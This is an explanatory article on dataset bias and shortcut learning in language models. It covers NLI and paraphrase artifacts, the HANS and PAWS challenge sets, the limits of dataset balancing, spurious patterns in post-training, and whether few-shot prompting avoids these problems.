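# Whether few-shot prompting avoids the dataset bias that fine-tuned language models learn

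## Dataset bias, fine-tuning and prompting

Dataset bias is a pattern linking inputs to labels that comes from how people collected the data rather than from the task itself. A language model trained on such data can learn a shortcut, which is a decision rule that uses the pattern, scores well on the dataset and fails where the pattern does not hold. Most of the well-known cases come from fine-tuning, in which developers train a general language model further on labelled examples of one task. With large models, users can instead try few-shot prompting, which means putting a few worked examples into the text the model reads and leaving its weights (the numbers that training adjusts) unchanged. Some researchers argue that prompting avoids the shortcuts because the weights never adapt to the biased data.

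### Two tasks and their training sets

Natural language inference (NLI) is the task of deciding whether one sentence implies another. The model reads a premise and a hypothesis and picks one of three labels: entailment if the premise makes the hypothesis true, contradiction if it makes it false, and neutral if it does neither. *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* (Williams, Nangia and Bowman, 2017) introduced MultiNLI (MNLI), a standard training set for this task. For example, one MNLI pair labeled entailment has the premise "At 8:34, the Boston Center controller received a third transmission from American 11" and the hypothesis "The Boston Center controller got a third transmission from American 11".

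Williams and colleagues took their premises from ten genres of English, including fiction, government documents and telephone conversations. For each premise, a crowd worker wrote three hypotheses: one definitely correct, one that might be correct, and one definitely incorrect. This produced 433,000 pairs, of which 392,702 are for training. The older Stanford NLI corpus (SNLI) used much the same procedure, with image captions as the premises.

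Paraphrase identification is deciding whether two sentences mean the same thing. Its usual training set is Quora Question Pairs (QQP), about 364,000 pairs of questions from Quora. In the Hugging Face copy, "Why was Christopher Columbus considered a villain?" is labeled a duplicate of a wordier version of the same question, while "What is software consulting?" and "What is Software consultant designation?" are labeled different. In *GLUE* (2018), a collection of language-understanding tests that includes QQP, 63% of the QQP pairs are not equivalent.

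### Annotation artifacts in SNLI

Crowd workers who write thousands of false sentences develop habits that leave traces in the data. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) measured these traces in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* by training a simple text classifier on the hypotheses alone. Nobody can judge whether a hypothesis follows from a premise without seeing the premise, so the classifier should have done little better than always guessing the most common label. On SNLI, it got 67.0% right, against 34.3% for guessing. On MNLI, it got about 53%, against about 35% for guessing.

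To find out which words gave the label away, they computed the pointwise mutual information (PMI) of each word with each label:

PMI(word, label) = log [ p(word, label) / ( p(word) × p(label) ) ]

The value is zero when a word and a label occur together exactly as often as chance predicts, and it rises as they occur together more often. "Sleeping" and "cat" were among the words most strongly associated with contradiction. "Sleeping" probably ranked high because it contradicts almost any activity a caption describes. "Cat" probably did because SNLI has many captions of dog photographs, and mentioning a cat is a quick way to write something false about a dog. Negation words such as "nobody" and "no" were also associated with contradiction. The instructions to the workers may have contributed to such associations. Their sample premise was about two dogs running through a field, and the sample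 entailment replaced the dogs with "animals" and the field with "outdoors". Both words became strong signs of entailment in the data.

Even the most frequent of the top five contradiction words in SNLI occurs in only 3.2% of contradictions, so the classifier's 67% accuracy depends on many cues that each appear in few examples. Some of these cues are oddly specific. In the NLI data that *HypoNLI* (2020) examined, 85.2% of the hypotheses containing "video games" were labeled contradiction.

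Whether a cue counts as bias depends partly on the definition. Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022) point out in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* that some researchers call a correlation spurious when there is no apparent reason for it, and others when it fails to carry over to new contexts. The correlation between "cat" and contradiction is spurious under both definitions. The correlation between "not" and contradiction is harder to classify, because it comes partly from the workers' habits and partly from the task itself, since negation is one way to contradict somebody. A model that answers "contradiction" whenever it meets "not" is still using a shortcut, and it will get some pairs wrong, such as "The shop is closed" and "The shop is not open", where the first sentence entails the second.

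Replacing the crowd workers with a language model does not remove the artifacts. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) reports the same test on hypotheses written by models. A classifier based on BERT (an early pretrained model from Google) and trained on human-written SNLI hypotheses scored 72% on SNLI's own hypotheses and 88% on GPT-4's. GPT-4's hypotheses seem to follow similar patterns to the crowd workers', but more consistently. Researchers are still working on the original artifacts. In *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026), the strongest contradiction cues for a hypothesis-only model are "not", "nobody", "no" and "never".

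### Word overlap and the challenge sets

Another shortcut is to compare the two sentences and answer "entailment" whenever the hypothesis repeats the premise's words. A model can do well with this shortcut because one easy way to write a true sentence about a premise is to delete some of its words. Gururangan and colleagues found that 8.8% of entailed hypotheses in SNLI consist entirely of words from the premise, compared with 0.2% of neutral and contradicting ones. MNLI showed a similar trend.

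McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) studied this rule in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*. They split it into three versions, each narrower than the one above it in the table, and counted the MNLI training pairs for and against each. (The counts for a broader version include those for the narrower ones.)

| Shortcut | The premise supposedly entails | A pair on which it fails | MNLI pairs for | MNLI pairs against |
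|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | any sentence built from its words | "The doctor was paid by the actor" / "The doctor paid the actor" | 2,158 | 261 |
| Subsequence | any unbroken run of its words | "The doctor near the actor danced" / "The actor danced" | 1,274 | 72 |
| Constituent | any complete phrase or clause in it | "If the artist slept, the actor ran" / "The artist slept" | 1,004 | 58 |

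Each pair in the last column is a counterexample, an example on which the shortcut gives the wrong answer. *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models* (Tu, Lalwani and colleagues, 2020) reports a higher count, 727 non-entailment pairs in which every hypothesis word also occurs in the premise. These pairs are still under 0.2% of the training set.

An ordinary test set comes from the same source as the training data and has the same imbalance, so it cannot show whether a model uses the meaning of the sentences or only counts shared words. Researchers test for this with challenge sets, in which a known shortcut gives wrong answers. To build one called HANS, McCoy and colleagues wrote five sentence templates on which the shortcut is right and five on which it is wrong for each of the three shortcuts, then generated 1,000 pairs from every template,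 for a total of 30,000. HANS has two labels, entailment and non-entailment, because the line between neutral and contradiction was often unclear for these sentences. A model that always follows the shortcut scores 100% on the entailment pairs and 0% on the non-entailment pairs, so the non-entailment score is more informative than the overall score of 50%.

PAWS does the same job for paraphrases. Zhang, Baldridge and He (2019) built it after noticing that only about 1,000 pairs in QQP have exactly the same words in both questions, and that 80% of those are paraphrases. Training on QQP therefore does little to teach a model to use word order. To make pairs where order matters, they wrote a program that labels each word in a sentence by type (adjective, place name and so on), then refills the slots with the same words in a different arrangement. It keeps the result only if a language model rates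 it as natural English. For example, "Can a bad person become good?" becomes "Can a good person become bad?" People then corrected or rejected the new sentences, and five raters judged whether each pair was a paraphrase. The experiments excluded pairs on which fewer than four raters agreed.

Swapping words usually changes a sentence's meaning, so Zhang and colleagues added pairs to the Wikipedia part of PAWS by translating sentences into German and back, which tends to reorder the words but keep the meaning. The Quora part uses only word swaps, and 31.3% of its pairs are paraphrases. Early models fine-tuned on MNLI and QQP did badly on the corresponding challenge sets.

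### The same data as a training set and as a prompt

Most of the models in these comparisons are first pretrained to predict text on a very large general corpus. Fine-tuning and prompting are two ways to apply a pretrained model to a specific task such as NLI.

For fine-tuning, MNLI is a table with columns for premise, hypothesis and label. One row has the premise "I am a lacto-vegetarian", the hypothesis "I enjoy eating cheese too much to abstain from dairy", and the label neutral. The model processes a small batch of rows and gives each possible label a probability for each row. The training procedure measures how far those probabilities are from the correct labels, adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error, and moves on to the next batch. Tu and colleagues went through the whole set 20 times, showing the model nearly eight million labelled pairs, counting repeats.

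Prompting turns the same row into running text. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), who introduced OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter model GPT-3 in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, used a simple wording for a related NLI dataset. In that wording the row becomes:

> I am a lacto-vegetarian. Question: I enjoy eating cheese too much to abstain from dairy. True, False, or Neither? Neither

A demonstration is a worked example with an input and its answer. A few-shot prompt contains several demonstrations followed by a new input without an answer, which the model then predicts. Brown and colleagues typically used 10 to 100 demonstrations, as many as fit in the model's context window. A zero-shot prompt has an instruction but no demonstrations. In-context learning means doing a task from examples in the prompt, without changing the model's weights. Chain-of-thought is intermediate reasoning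 that the model writes before its answer, and it can be used with either kind of prompt.

Prompt-based fine-tuning uses prompts, but for the question of dataset bias it is a form of fine-tuning. As Du, He and colleagues (2022) explain in their survey *Shortcut Learning of Large Language Models in Natural Language Understanding*, the method phrases the task as a prompt and then updates the model's weights on labelled examples.

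A prompt can use examples from the same data as fine-tuning. In *Prompting GPT-3 To Be Reliable*, Si, Gan and colleagues (2022) took 16 random demonstrations from MNLI for one test and 16 from QQP for another. A sample this small contains very little of the overlap pattern. McCoy and colleagues' counts show that about 0.6% of MNLI training pairs have a hypothesis made entirely of words from the premise, so roughly nine in ten random prompts of 16 pairs would contain no such pair. Fine-tuning exposes a model to about 2,400 of them on every pass through the data. Partial overlap is far more common, though, and a 16-pair prompt will usually include some.

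Si and colleagues then tested the model on HANS and PAWS. Test data is in-distribution if it comes from the same source as the training examples or demonstrations, so that the joint probability of inputs and labels, P(X, Y), is the same for both. Test data from a different source is out-of-distribution, as HANS is for a model that has seen only MNLI. The generalisation gap is in-distribution accuracy minus out-of-distribution accuracy. A small gap is good only if in-distribution accuracy is high, because a model that guesses on both kinds of data also has no gap.

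### Two senses of "rare combination"

Models with shortcuts tend to fail on rare combinations, but the phrase covers two situations that call for different abilities.

HANS includes examples that combine high word overlap with non-entailment. Both occur in the MNLI training data, but seldom together. The verbs are familiar to a model trained on MNLI, because McCoy and colleagues used only those that appear there at least 50 times in each grammatical pattern they needed. These examples are difficult because the training data also supports a competing rule, that high overlap means entailment, which gives the wrong answer.

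In the other situation, known parts are combined in a new way. One example uses SCAN, a set of artificial navigation commands that Lake and Baroni introduced in *Generalization without systematicity* (2017). A network reads a command such as "jump around left" and has to output the right actions, in this case a left turn and a jump, repeated four times. In *Rearranging the Familiar* (2018), Loula, Baroni and Lake trained a network on commands with "right" ("walk right") and commands with "around" ("jump around left"), but left out every command that put "around right" after a verb like "jump" or "walk". The network scored 2.46% on the missing commands. When the training data included "around right" with the other verbs, and only "jump around right" was missing, it scored 98.43%. The network could almost always apply a known phrase to another verb, but could almost never work out the phrase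 from its two words. It was a small recurrent network with no pretraining, so these scores are little evidence of how a large model would do.

SCAN's training data leaves out a combination of two rules, so the learner must apply together rules it has only seen apart. The data has no misleading majority like MNLI's, so a method could plausibly help with one problem and not the other. A prompted model that never picks up the overlap rule from MNLI may do well on HANS, but that alone would not enable it to combine the rules in SCAN.

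If prompting handles either situation better than fine-tuning, the reason is hard to identify because many comparisons change more than one thing. Si and colleagues compared a prompted GPT-3 with fine-tuned models of about 350 million parameters, so a better result for GPT-3 could come from its fixed weights or from its size. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) came closer to a controlled test in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*. They gave large pretrained models the same invented material either in the prompt or through fine-tuning, and in one experiment they held out particular combinations of rules.

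## How fine-tuning learns dataset bias, and why balancing the data does not remove it

Fine-tuning lowers a model's average error on the training examples, so if two rules fit those examples equally well, the error gives no reason to prefer the intended one. *Hard battles and easy victories in robustifying NLP models* (He He, 2022) illustrates this with a handful of film reviews. The positive ones, such as "Definitely worth the watch !", all end in an exclamation mark, and the negative ones, such as "Boring as hell", do not. A model could classify every training review correctly either by recognizing recommendations or by looking for the exclamation mark. The two rules give different answers only on a review like "Complete waste of two hours of my time!", which is negative but ends in an exclamation mark.

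Real datasets usually contain a few counterexamples to the shortcut, so it fits the data slightly worse than the intended rule does. The gap grows with the number of counterexamples.

### Average loss and rare counterexamples

The error on one example is its loss, usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct label. It is near zero when the model is confident and right, and it grows without limit as that probability approaches zero. Training lowers the average loss L over all n examples. If group g contains n_g of the examples and has an average loss of L_g, then

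L = Σ_g (n_g / n) × L_g

so each group counts in proportion to its share of the data.

In a hypothetical NLI dataset of 100,000 pairs labeled entailment or non-entailment, 10,000 pairs have high word overlap between premise and hypothesis, and 300 of these are non-entailments. A model that answers "entailment" on every high-overlap pair and gets the other 90,000 pairs right is wrong on 300 pairs, so the shortcut lowers its accuracy by only 0.3 percentage points, both on this dataset and on an ordinary test set. On a challenge set of high-overlap pairs, half of them entailments, the model would score 50%, which is chance level.

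Training minimizes the loss, though, not the number of mistakes. If the model uses only overlap on the 10,000 pairs, it does best by giving each a 97% probability of entailment. This lowers their average loss from 0.69, the value for guessing, to 0.13. The 300 counterexamples account for 78% of the remaining loss. They therefore have little influence early in fine-tuning, when learning the shortcut lowers the loss much faster, and more influence later. By then, however, the model can also lower its loss by memorizing the 300 pairs, which would not help it with new ones.

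Models can also learn shortcuts when they are trained on reasoning problems. *Mitigating Shortcut Reasoning in Language Models* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) points out that the average loss does not distinguish examples that teach reasoning from examples that a model can fit with a superficial pattern. Examples of the second kind often have correct labels, so a filter for bad labels misses them. In one of the paper's tasks, a model has to decide whether two numbers add up to at least 10, and the shortcut is to check whether the first number is at least 5. When 70% of the training examples followed a shortcut, a model trained the standard way scored 68.8 on accuracy and 19.4 on robustness, averaged over three tasks. The model had only 3.2 million parameters and the data was synthetic, so this is weak evidence about large language models.

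### What happens when the counterexamples are gone

On some challenge sets, pretrained models do better than the invented case suggests. Tu and colleagues fine-tuned several of them, along with a BERT-base model with no pretraining. RoBERTa has the same design as BERT but was pretrained on about ten times as much text. The table shows each model's accuracy in percent.

| Model | MNLI | HANS | QQP | PAWS (Quora part) |
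|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base without pretraining | 67.9 | 49.9 | 83.0 | 40.6 |
| BERT-base | 84.5 | 62.5 | 90.8 | 36.1 |
| BERT-large | 86.2 | 71.4 | 91.3 | 40.1 |
| RoBERTa-base | 87.4 | 74.1 | 91.5 | 42.6 |
| RoBERTa-large | 89.1 | 77.1 | 89.0 | 39.5 |

Pretraining raised HANS accuracy from chance to as much as 77% but made little difference on PAWS. One possible explanation for the HANS result is that pretraining gives a model enough knowledge of language to ignore the shortcut by itself. Tu and colleagues proposed another explanation, that pretrained models are better at learning from the few counterexamples in the fine-tuning data.

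To test this, they sorted MNLI's non-entailment pairs by the share of hypothesis words that also occur in the premise, and removed the pairs with the highest share before fine-tuning. After they removed 6.4% of the training data, most of the pretrained models scored close to 50% on HANS, about the same as the models with no pretraining. RoBERTa-large scored slightly higher. Removing the same number of random pairs did not cause a comparable drop. Since 6.4% of MNLI is about 25,000 pairs, far more than the 727 counterexamples with complete overlap, the models had probably learned from pairs with partial overlap as well.

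Removing fewer examples still clearly lowered accuracy on PAWS. Tu and colleagues trained BERT-base on QQP together with several related datasets, which raised its PAWS accuracy from 36.1% to 45.9%. They then removed 228 QQP counterexamples, about 0.06% of QQP, in which the two questions shared all their words but differed in meaning. Accuracy fell to 38.2%, erasing most of the improvement. When they removed 228 random examples instead, accuracy fell only to 44.3%.

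The kind of counterexample also seems to matter. About 85% of the 727 counterexamples in MNLI contradict only lexical overlap, the broadest of the three HANS shortcuts. BERT-base scored 75.8% on the lexical overlap part of HANS, but 59.1% on the constituent part and 52.7% on the subsequence part.

The timing of BERT-base's improvements fits the loss calculation. Its MNLI accuracy stopped rising after about three passes through the data, but its HANS accuracy kept rising until around the tenth. The training loss on non-entailment pairs with at least 80% overlap took more than 15 passes to get near zero. A developer who stops fine-tuning when ordinary test accuracy levels off will therefore stop before the model has fully learned the counterexamples.

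Accuracy on PAWS probably improved less because its sentences are harder and QQP has only 247 counterexamples like them. When Tu and colleagues fine-tuned models directly on about 12,000 examples from each challenge set, every model quickly reached 100% on HANS but had difficulty reaching about 90% on PAWS. PAWS sentences average 20.7 words, compared with 9.2 for HANS.

Pretrained models can learn something from a few hundred counterexamples, and much more from thousands, so it is too strong to say that fine-tuned models cannot handle rare combinations. That claim is closest to true when the fine-tuning data contains no counterexamples. Tu and colleagues conclude that pretraining did not let their models extrapolate to patterns absent from the fine-tuning data. But the 100% score on HANS is less impressive than it looks, because the training and test sentences came from the same 30 templates.

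Some failures on HANS may come from unfamiliar grammar rather than the overlap shortcut, because HANS uses constructions that are rare in MNLI, such as "Probably the artists saw the authors". Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, fine-tuned RoBERTa-large on MNLI and found that it got 56.2% of HANS's non-entailment pairs right. It got 93.6% right on non-entailment pairs from MNLI's own development set in which over 80% of the hypothesis words occur in the premise. For BERT-base, the scores were 12.9% and 82.5%. The comparison is not quite even, because a hypothesis with 85% of its words from the premise still has room for a "not", which would let the model get the right answer through a different shortcut.

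### Competency problems

If the trouble comes from the proportions in the data, an obvious remedy is to change the proportions. Dataset builders do this by adding examples, removing them, or giving some more weight than others. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, set out a very strict standard for what the result should look like. They call a task a competency problem if no single feature, such as the presence of one word, says anything about the label on its own:

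p(y | x_i) = 1/|Y|

Here x_i is the presence of word i, y is any label and |Y| is the number of labels. (They write the condition for two labels, where the value is 0.5.)

By this standard, exactly half of the film reviews containing "amazing" should be positive, although most real reviews with the word surely are. Gardner and colleagues accept this, and accept that a system meant only to classify reviews may as well use the correlation. They want to test whether a machine understands language. A competent reader knows that "amazing" can appear in a sarcastic or negated sentence and would not decide on that word alone.

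They also show why collecting more data does not help. Imagine a worker who draws examples from a perfectly balanced source but throws away a fraction r of those in which "amazing" goes with a negative label. For every positive "amazing" review that stays in the dataset, 1 − r negative ones stay on average, so

p(positive | amazing) = 1 / (2 − r)

If the worker rejects half of the negative examples, two thirds of the remaining examples are positive. The formula does not include the size of the dataset, so a dataset ten times as large has the same bias. Gardner and colleagues think only that the results look similar, not that workers literally behave this way.

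A larger dataset does make small biases easier to detect. Their test for a word that appears n times, with a label share of p̂ where balance would give p₀, is

z = (p̂ − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀) / n)

With two labels and a threshold of z = 5, a word that appears 100 times counts as biased only if at least 75% of its examples share a label, while a word that appears 10,000 times needs only 52.5%. On SNLI, this test picks out many common words that a ranking by PMI would miss, because each is only slightly more frequent with one label. The words most strongly tied to "neutral" were "for" and "to", and the word most strongly tied to "entailment" was "there".

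Such weak correlations still affected a fine-tuned model. Gardner and colleagues gave single words as input to a version of ALBERT-base, a small relative of BERT, that had been fine-tuned on SNLI. For each label, they compared the 50 words with the highest z-scores and the 50 with the lowest. The high-scoring words raised the model's probability for their label by 14.7 points for entailment, 12.5 for contradiction and 7.9 for neutral. One-word inputs are very unnatural, so the test shows what the model has learned about each word but not how much it relies on that word in a full sentence.

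One way to repair a dataset is to make small changes to existing examples and relabel them. Gardner and colleagues prove that, if each word is edited independently of the others, the practical way to balance the data is to make edits that flip the label half the time. They treat this as a guideline, because people don't edit the words of a sentence independently. If every edit flips the label, a word that the editors leave in place can end up with the opposite correlation. People had already edited two datasets this way. For BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about short texts, the median flip rate was 43%, and most of the imbalance disappeared from the edited questions. For IMDb film reviews, every edit flipped the label, and the edited reviews were about as imbalanced as the originals.

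### The argument against balancing

Schwartz and Stanovsky accept the argument that any single word can mislead a model, but say that it applies equally to combinations of words. Their example is a sentiment dataset with four training texts:

| Text | Label |
|---|---|
| very good | positive |
| very bad | negative |
| not good | negative |
| not bad | positive |

Each of the four words appears once with each label, so the dataset meets Gardner and colleagues' condition. A model can learn the dataset by working out what "not" does or by memorizing the four pairs of words. A model that memorizes the pairs will label "not very good" positive, because it contains "very good", and will have to guess on "good" alone. Longer phrases such as "worst day ever" can mislead a model in the same way.

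Schwartz and Stanovsky use XOR to respond to the proposal to balance pairs of words too. XOR is a function of two binary inputs that is 1 when exactly one of them is 1.

| Inputs | Original label | Label of the example added for balance |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 1 |

In the original data, each input alone is already balanced across the labels, but a model can learn the function from the two inputs together. Balancing the pairs means adding every pair again with the opposite label, which leaves nothing to learn. Likewise, if the longest document in a text dataset has n words, balancing every combination of up to n words removes all the information about the labels. Balancing shorter combinations might remove the shortcuts and keep the task learnable, but Schwartz and Stanovsky leave open whether such a middle level exists and whether any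 balancing method could find it.

Schwartz and Stanovsky also doubt that a fully balanced dataset would be desirable, because some correlations are useful defaults. For example, an elephant is normally taller than a zebra, and people are normally happy to get a present. Strict balancing would remove these correlations because they have exceptions. But readers rely on such assumptions because most texts leave a lot unsaid. Schwartz and Stanovsky do think, however, that models should not use social stereotypes as defaults.

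Defaults can also make a model confident when it should be unsure. Schwartz and Stanovsky gave a RoBERTa-large sentiment model the sentence "To my great surprise, the movie turned out different than what I thought." The sentence leaves unclear whether the writer liked the film, but the model classified it as positive with 99.99% confidence, and "great" or "surprise" was among the three most influential words. They want models to abstain or ask a question in such cases, and they suggest relying less on fine-tuning with large datasets.

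Their argument is about removing all spurious correlations. They agree that balancing can remove some, and that models often generalize better as a result. The XOR example is not an argument against balancing overlap in MNLI, for instance, because the data would still contain plenty of information about the labels.

### Which correlations do harm

Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, objects to treating all correlations between words and labels alike. Suppose "pizza" and "amazing" are both correlated with positive reviews in a dataset. In "the pizza was amazing", replacing "pizza" with "movie" keeps the sentiment the same, but replacing "amazing" with "greasy" reverses it. A new group of reviewers could also easily dislike pizza, but they are unlikely to use "amazing" as an insult. The pizza correlation is therefore much more likely to fail on new data.

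Eisenstein also uses a toy grammar to show how hard the balance condition is to meet. Every sentence in the grammar has a topic, a verb that may be negated, and an adjective. For each part of the sentence to be uncorrelated with sentiment, each topic must get good and bad reviews equally often, negation must be equally common in both, and exactly half of all sentences must contain a negation. Ordinary text would almost never meet these conditions, even if its writers were unbiased. A statistical test can find the correlations, but deciding which ones are harmful requires knowledge of the task.

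Joshi and colleagues use two probabilities to describe how a feature relates to a label. The probability of necessity is the chance that an example's label would change if the feature changed. The probability of sufficiency is the chance that adding the feature to an example with a different label would produce the label in question. A director's name in a film review scores low on both, so a model should ignore it. Word overlap in NLI has high necessity, because replacing a shared word usually breaks the entailment, but low sufficiency, so a good model has to combine it with other information, such as word order.

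In an experiment by Joshi and colleagues, balancing the data worked better for an irrelevant feature than for a necessary one. The irrelevant feature was "!!", added to MNLI hypotheses, mostly neutral ones, and the necessary feature was word overlap. According to He He's slides on the experiment, training on data in which the feature was independent of the label led to good out-of-distribution accuracy for "!!". For overlap, a large gap remained between high-overlap pairs, which were in-distribution, and low-overlap pairs, which were not. This is probably because the rest of the sentence determines the label in the same way whether or not "!!" is present, while a change in overlap changes what information the model needs. The label depends on details such as word order when overlap is high, and more on what the new words mean when it is low.

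### Balancing thousands of words at once

Serrano, Dodge and Smith (2023), in *Stubborn Lexical Bias in Data and Models*, tried something close to Gardner and colleagues' condition on real datasets. They left the examples unchanged but used a computer search to give each one a weight, so that the labels were as even as possible for every word appearing at least 100 times (3,866 words in SNLI). They also applied the method to MNLI, QQP and QNLI. In QNLI, the task is to decide whether a sentence contains the answer to a question. The table shows how much, on average, the labels' shares among examples with a given word, or a given pair of neighboring words, differ from their shares overall. A smaller difference means the data is better balanced.

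| Dataset | Words, before | Words, after | Word pairs, before | Word pairs, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 0.057 | 0.040 | 0.059 | 0.122 |
| QNLI | 0.042 | 0.012 | 0.134 | 0.173 |
| QQP | 0.154 | 0.047 | 0.215 | 0.224 |
| MNLI | 0.022 | 0.084 | not measured | not measured |

The method failed on MNLI, whose single words were already fairly balanced. On the other three datasets, it made single words more balanced but word pairs less balanced, as the "very good" example suggests it might. The word-pair figures come from 200 randomly chosen pairs per dataset.

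Serrano and colleagues then fine-tuned RoBERTa-large on the reweighted data. To test for bias, they took the 50 words most strongly tied to each label and split the test examples containing them into two sets, one with the word's usual label and one with a different label. A model that had not learned the bias should be about equally accurate on both. On SNLI, the probability of seeing such a large difference by chance was below 10⁻²² for each model trained on the original data and about 10⁻¹⁴ after reweighting. On QQP, the highest probability across three runs rose from about 10⁻¹⁷ to 10⁻⁵. On QNLI, the evidence of bias was weak even before reweighting. These probabilities measure how certain it is that some bias remains, not how much reweighting reduced it.

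To test whether the remaining bias came from pretraining, Serrano and colleagues trained small recurrent networks from scratch on the same data. All of them were biased too, including those trained on reweighted data, so the fine-tuning data was enough to cause the bias.

One explanation is that the models learned the word pairs, which the reweighting had made more informative. Another is that giving examples more weight does not make them more varied. In SNLI's training set, 2,368 examples containing "nobody" are contradictions and only 13 are not. To balance that word alone, each of the 13 would need about 364 times the weight of each contradiction. Reweighting changes the factor n_g/n in the average loss, so errors on those 13 pairs count for much more, but the model still has only 13 pairs to learn from, and some of them may be of poor quality. Tu and colleagues' results suggest that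 new and varied counterexamples would help more, but someone has to know about the shortcut to write them.

### Planted patterns in newer training methods

The fine-tuned language models in these experiments had at most about 350 million parameters and mostly chose between two or three labels. Developers now fine-tune much larger models to write whole answers. They often start with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to reproduce good answers, and then use a method that trains on people's preferences. Two such methods are Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which uses pairs of a preferred and a rejected answer, and Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which only needs each answer to be rated good or bad.

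In *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025) planted misleading patterns in the training data for all three methods. They used Llama models with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters, and put each pattern in either 10% or 90% of the data. The table shows the three models' average accuracy in percent, first with the pattern in 10% of the data and then in 90%.

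| Planted pattern | SFT | DPO | KTO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about a text: every preferred answer is "no answer" | 46.5 → 10.8 | 30.9 → 28.4 | 30.7 → 20.0 |
| Questions about a text: the answer is never in the first 30% of it | 43.9 → 32.0 | 30.5 → 30.1 | 30.2 → 29.0 |
| Questions about a text: preferred answers contain a date | 39.9 → 42.3 | 31.1 → 30.2 | 30.4 → 31.7 |
| Arithmetic: preferred solutions contain certain words | 55.1 → 56.7 | 77.5 → 78.1 | 80.2 → 80.7 |
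| Arithmetic: all answers lie between 1 and 5 | 53.8 → 64.3 | 78.7 → 77.9 | 80.0 → 75.1 |

The damage ranged from severe to none. The worst pattern let the model avoid the task, since it could always reply "no answer" without reading. A model that adds a needless date to a correct answer is still correct, so measuring accuracy would not show that it had learned the pattern. The restricted range in arithmetic was not much of a shortcut either. In one example, Shuieh and colleagues brought the answer into the range by adding a final division by 20, so the model still had to do all the arithmetic.

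Preference training's apparent safety advantage over SFT in the first two rows may partly reflect its lower learning rates. The learning rate, which sets the size of each change to the weights, was four times as high for SFT as for KTO and nearly seven times as high as for DPO. No model was trained on clean data, so comparing 10% with 90% may miss harm already done at 10%.

Large models can also learn shortcuts that nobody deliberately put in the data. In *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs*, Clarke, Karn and colleagues (2026) studied CLADDER, a 2023 program that generates yes/no questions about cause and effect. Many of its questions give several probabilities and ask whether some action would make an outcome more likely. The intended solution uses the causal relationships described in the question. But for one common type of question, a model can get nearly every answer right by comparing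 the first two probabilities and checking whether the question asks about an increase or a decrease.

Clarke and colleagues fine-tuned four open models with 3 to 32 billion parameters on CLADDER questions. Before fine-tuning, the models scored between 52% and 64%. All four passed 80% after 2,000 examples and 94% after 16,000. Clarke and colleagues also trained a random forest, a simple classifier made of many decision trees, on surface features such as the length of the question, the presence of certain phrases and the order of the probabilities. It got 87% right without any causal reasoning, so shortcuts alone could produce most of the accuracy that the fine-tuned models reached.

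The four models also improved on CounterBench, a separate set of causal questions with similar wording, where guessing scores 50%. They scored about 50% before fine-tuning and between 59% and 72% after fine-tuning on 4,000 CLADDER examples. But the random forest, also trained only on CLADDER, scored 79% on CounterBench. Shortcuts can therefore carry over from one test to the other, so the improvement does not necessarily mean that the models learned something general.

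This does not prove that the fine-tuned models use the same shortcuts as the random forest. They score 94% on CLADDER, compared with 87% for the random forest, and the difference could come from subtler patterns or from some real causal reasoning. One way to find out is to delete the information needed for a correct solution and see whether accuracy falls. Clarke and colleagues did this with five frontier models, which still scored 11 to 21 points above chance on the now unsolvable questions. They report no such test for the four models they fine-tuned.

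## Why prompting might avoid dataset bias

Repairing a dataset requires knowing which of its patterns are harmful, and some harmful patterns usually remain afterward. A more radical response is to stop fine-tuning on large labeled datasets.

### The argument and its limits

Brown and colleagues gave the argument as one of three reasons for building GPT-3. They argued that a model has more potential to exploit spurious correlations when it is more expressive and its training data is narrower. Fine-tuning combines the two, because developers make a model large so that it can absorb a huge amount of text in pretraining, and then train it on one narrow task. Few-shot prompting skips the second stage, so the model has less opportunity to adapt to the oddities of a single dataset.

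The point about narrow data fits the experiments on MNLI, where removing the pairs that contradict the overlap shortcut brought most pretrained models down to about chance on HANS. The point about expressiveness fits less well, because BERT-large and RoBERTa-large did better on HANS than their smaller versions after the same fine-tuning. Extra capacity helps a model learn the exceptions to a shortcut as well as the shortcut itself.

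Brown and colleagues did not test the argument. They left fine-tuning GPT-3 to future work, so they could not compare the same model with and without fine-tuning. They also reported that few-shot results were still mostly worse than those of the best fine-tuned models, and that GPT-3 performed poorly on some NLI data.

Schwartz and Stanovsky turned the argument into a proposal, under the heading "The End of Large-Scale Fine-Tuning?" They think large pretrained models have arguably already acquired many of the skills that fine-tuning used to teach. If so, a few dozen examples may be enough, and a model given so few won't be exposed to most of the patterns that crowd workers leave in a large dataset. As a rule of thumb, they suggest considering few-shot setups for tasks where the best models approach or exceed human performance. They are less sure about tasks such as summarization and dialogue,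 because pretraining may not teach the necessary skills. They also recommend that dataset builders focus on large test sets instead of large training sets.

Both teams concede that bias can still come from pretraining. Brown and colleagues expect a zero-shot prompt to avoid spurious correlations unless these "occur very broadly across the large corpus of pre-training data". For few-shot prompts, they claim only a reduced risk. Schwartz and Stanovsky add that a model may pick up some correlations from the few examples. They expect less of this when the weights stay fixed. That condition matters because they also use "few-shot" for methods that fine-tune a model on a few dozen examples.

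### Demonstrations and tasks the model already knows

A prompt that taught the model a task from scratch could teach it the shortcut too. The argument is therefore stronger if the model can already do the task and uses the demonstrations mainly to work out which task the user wants. Brown and colleagues left open whether this happens.

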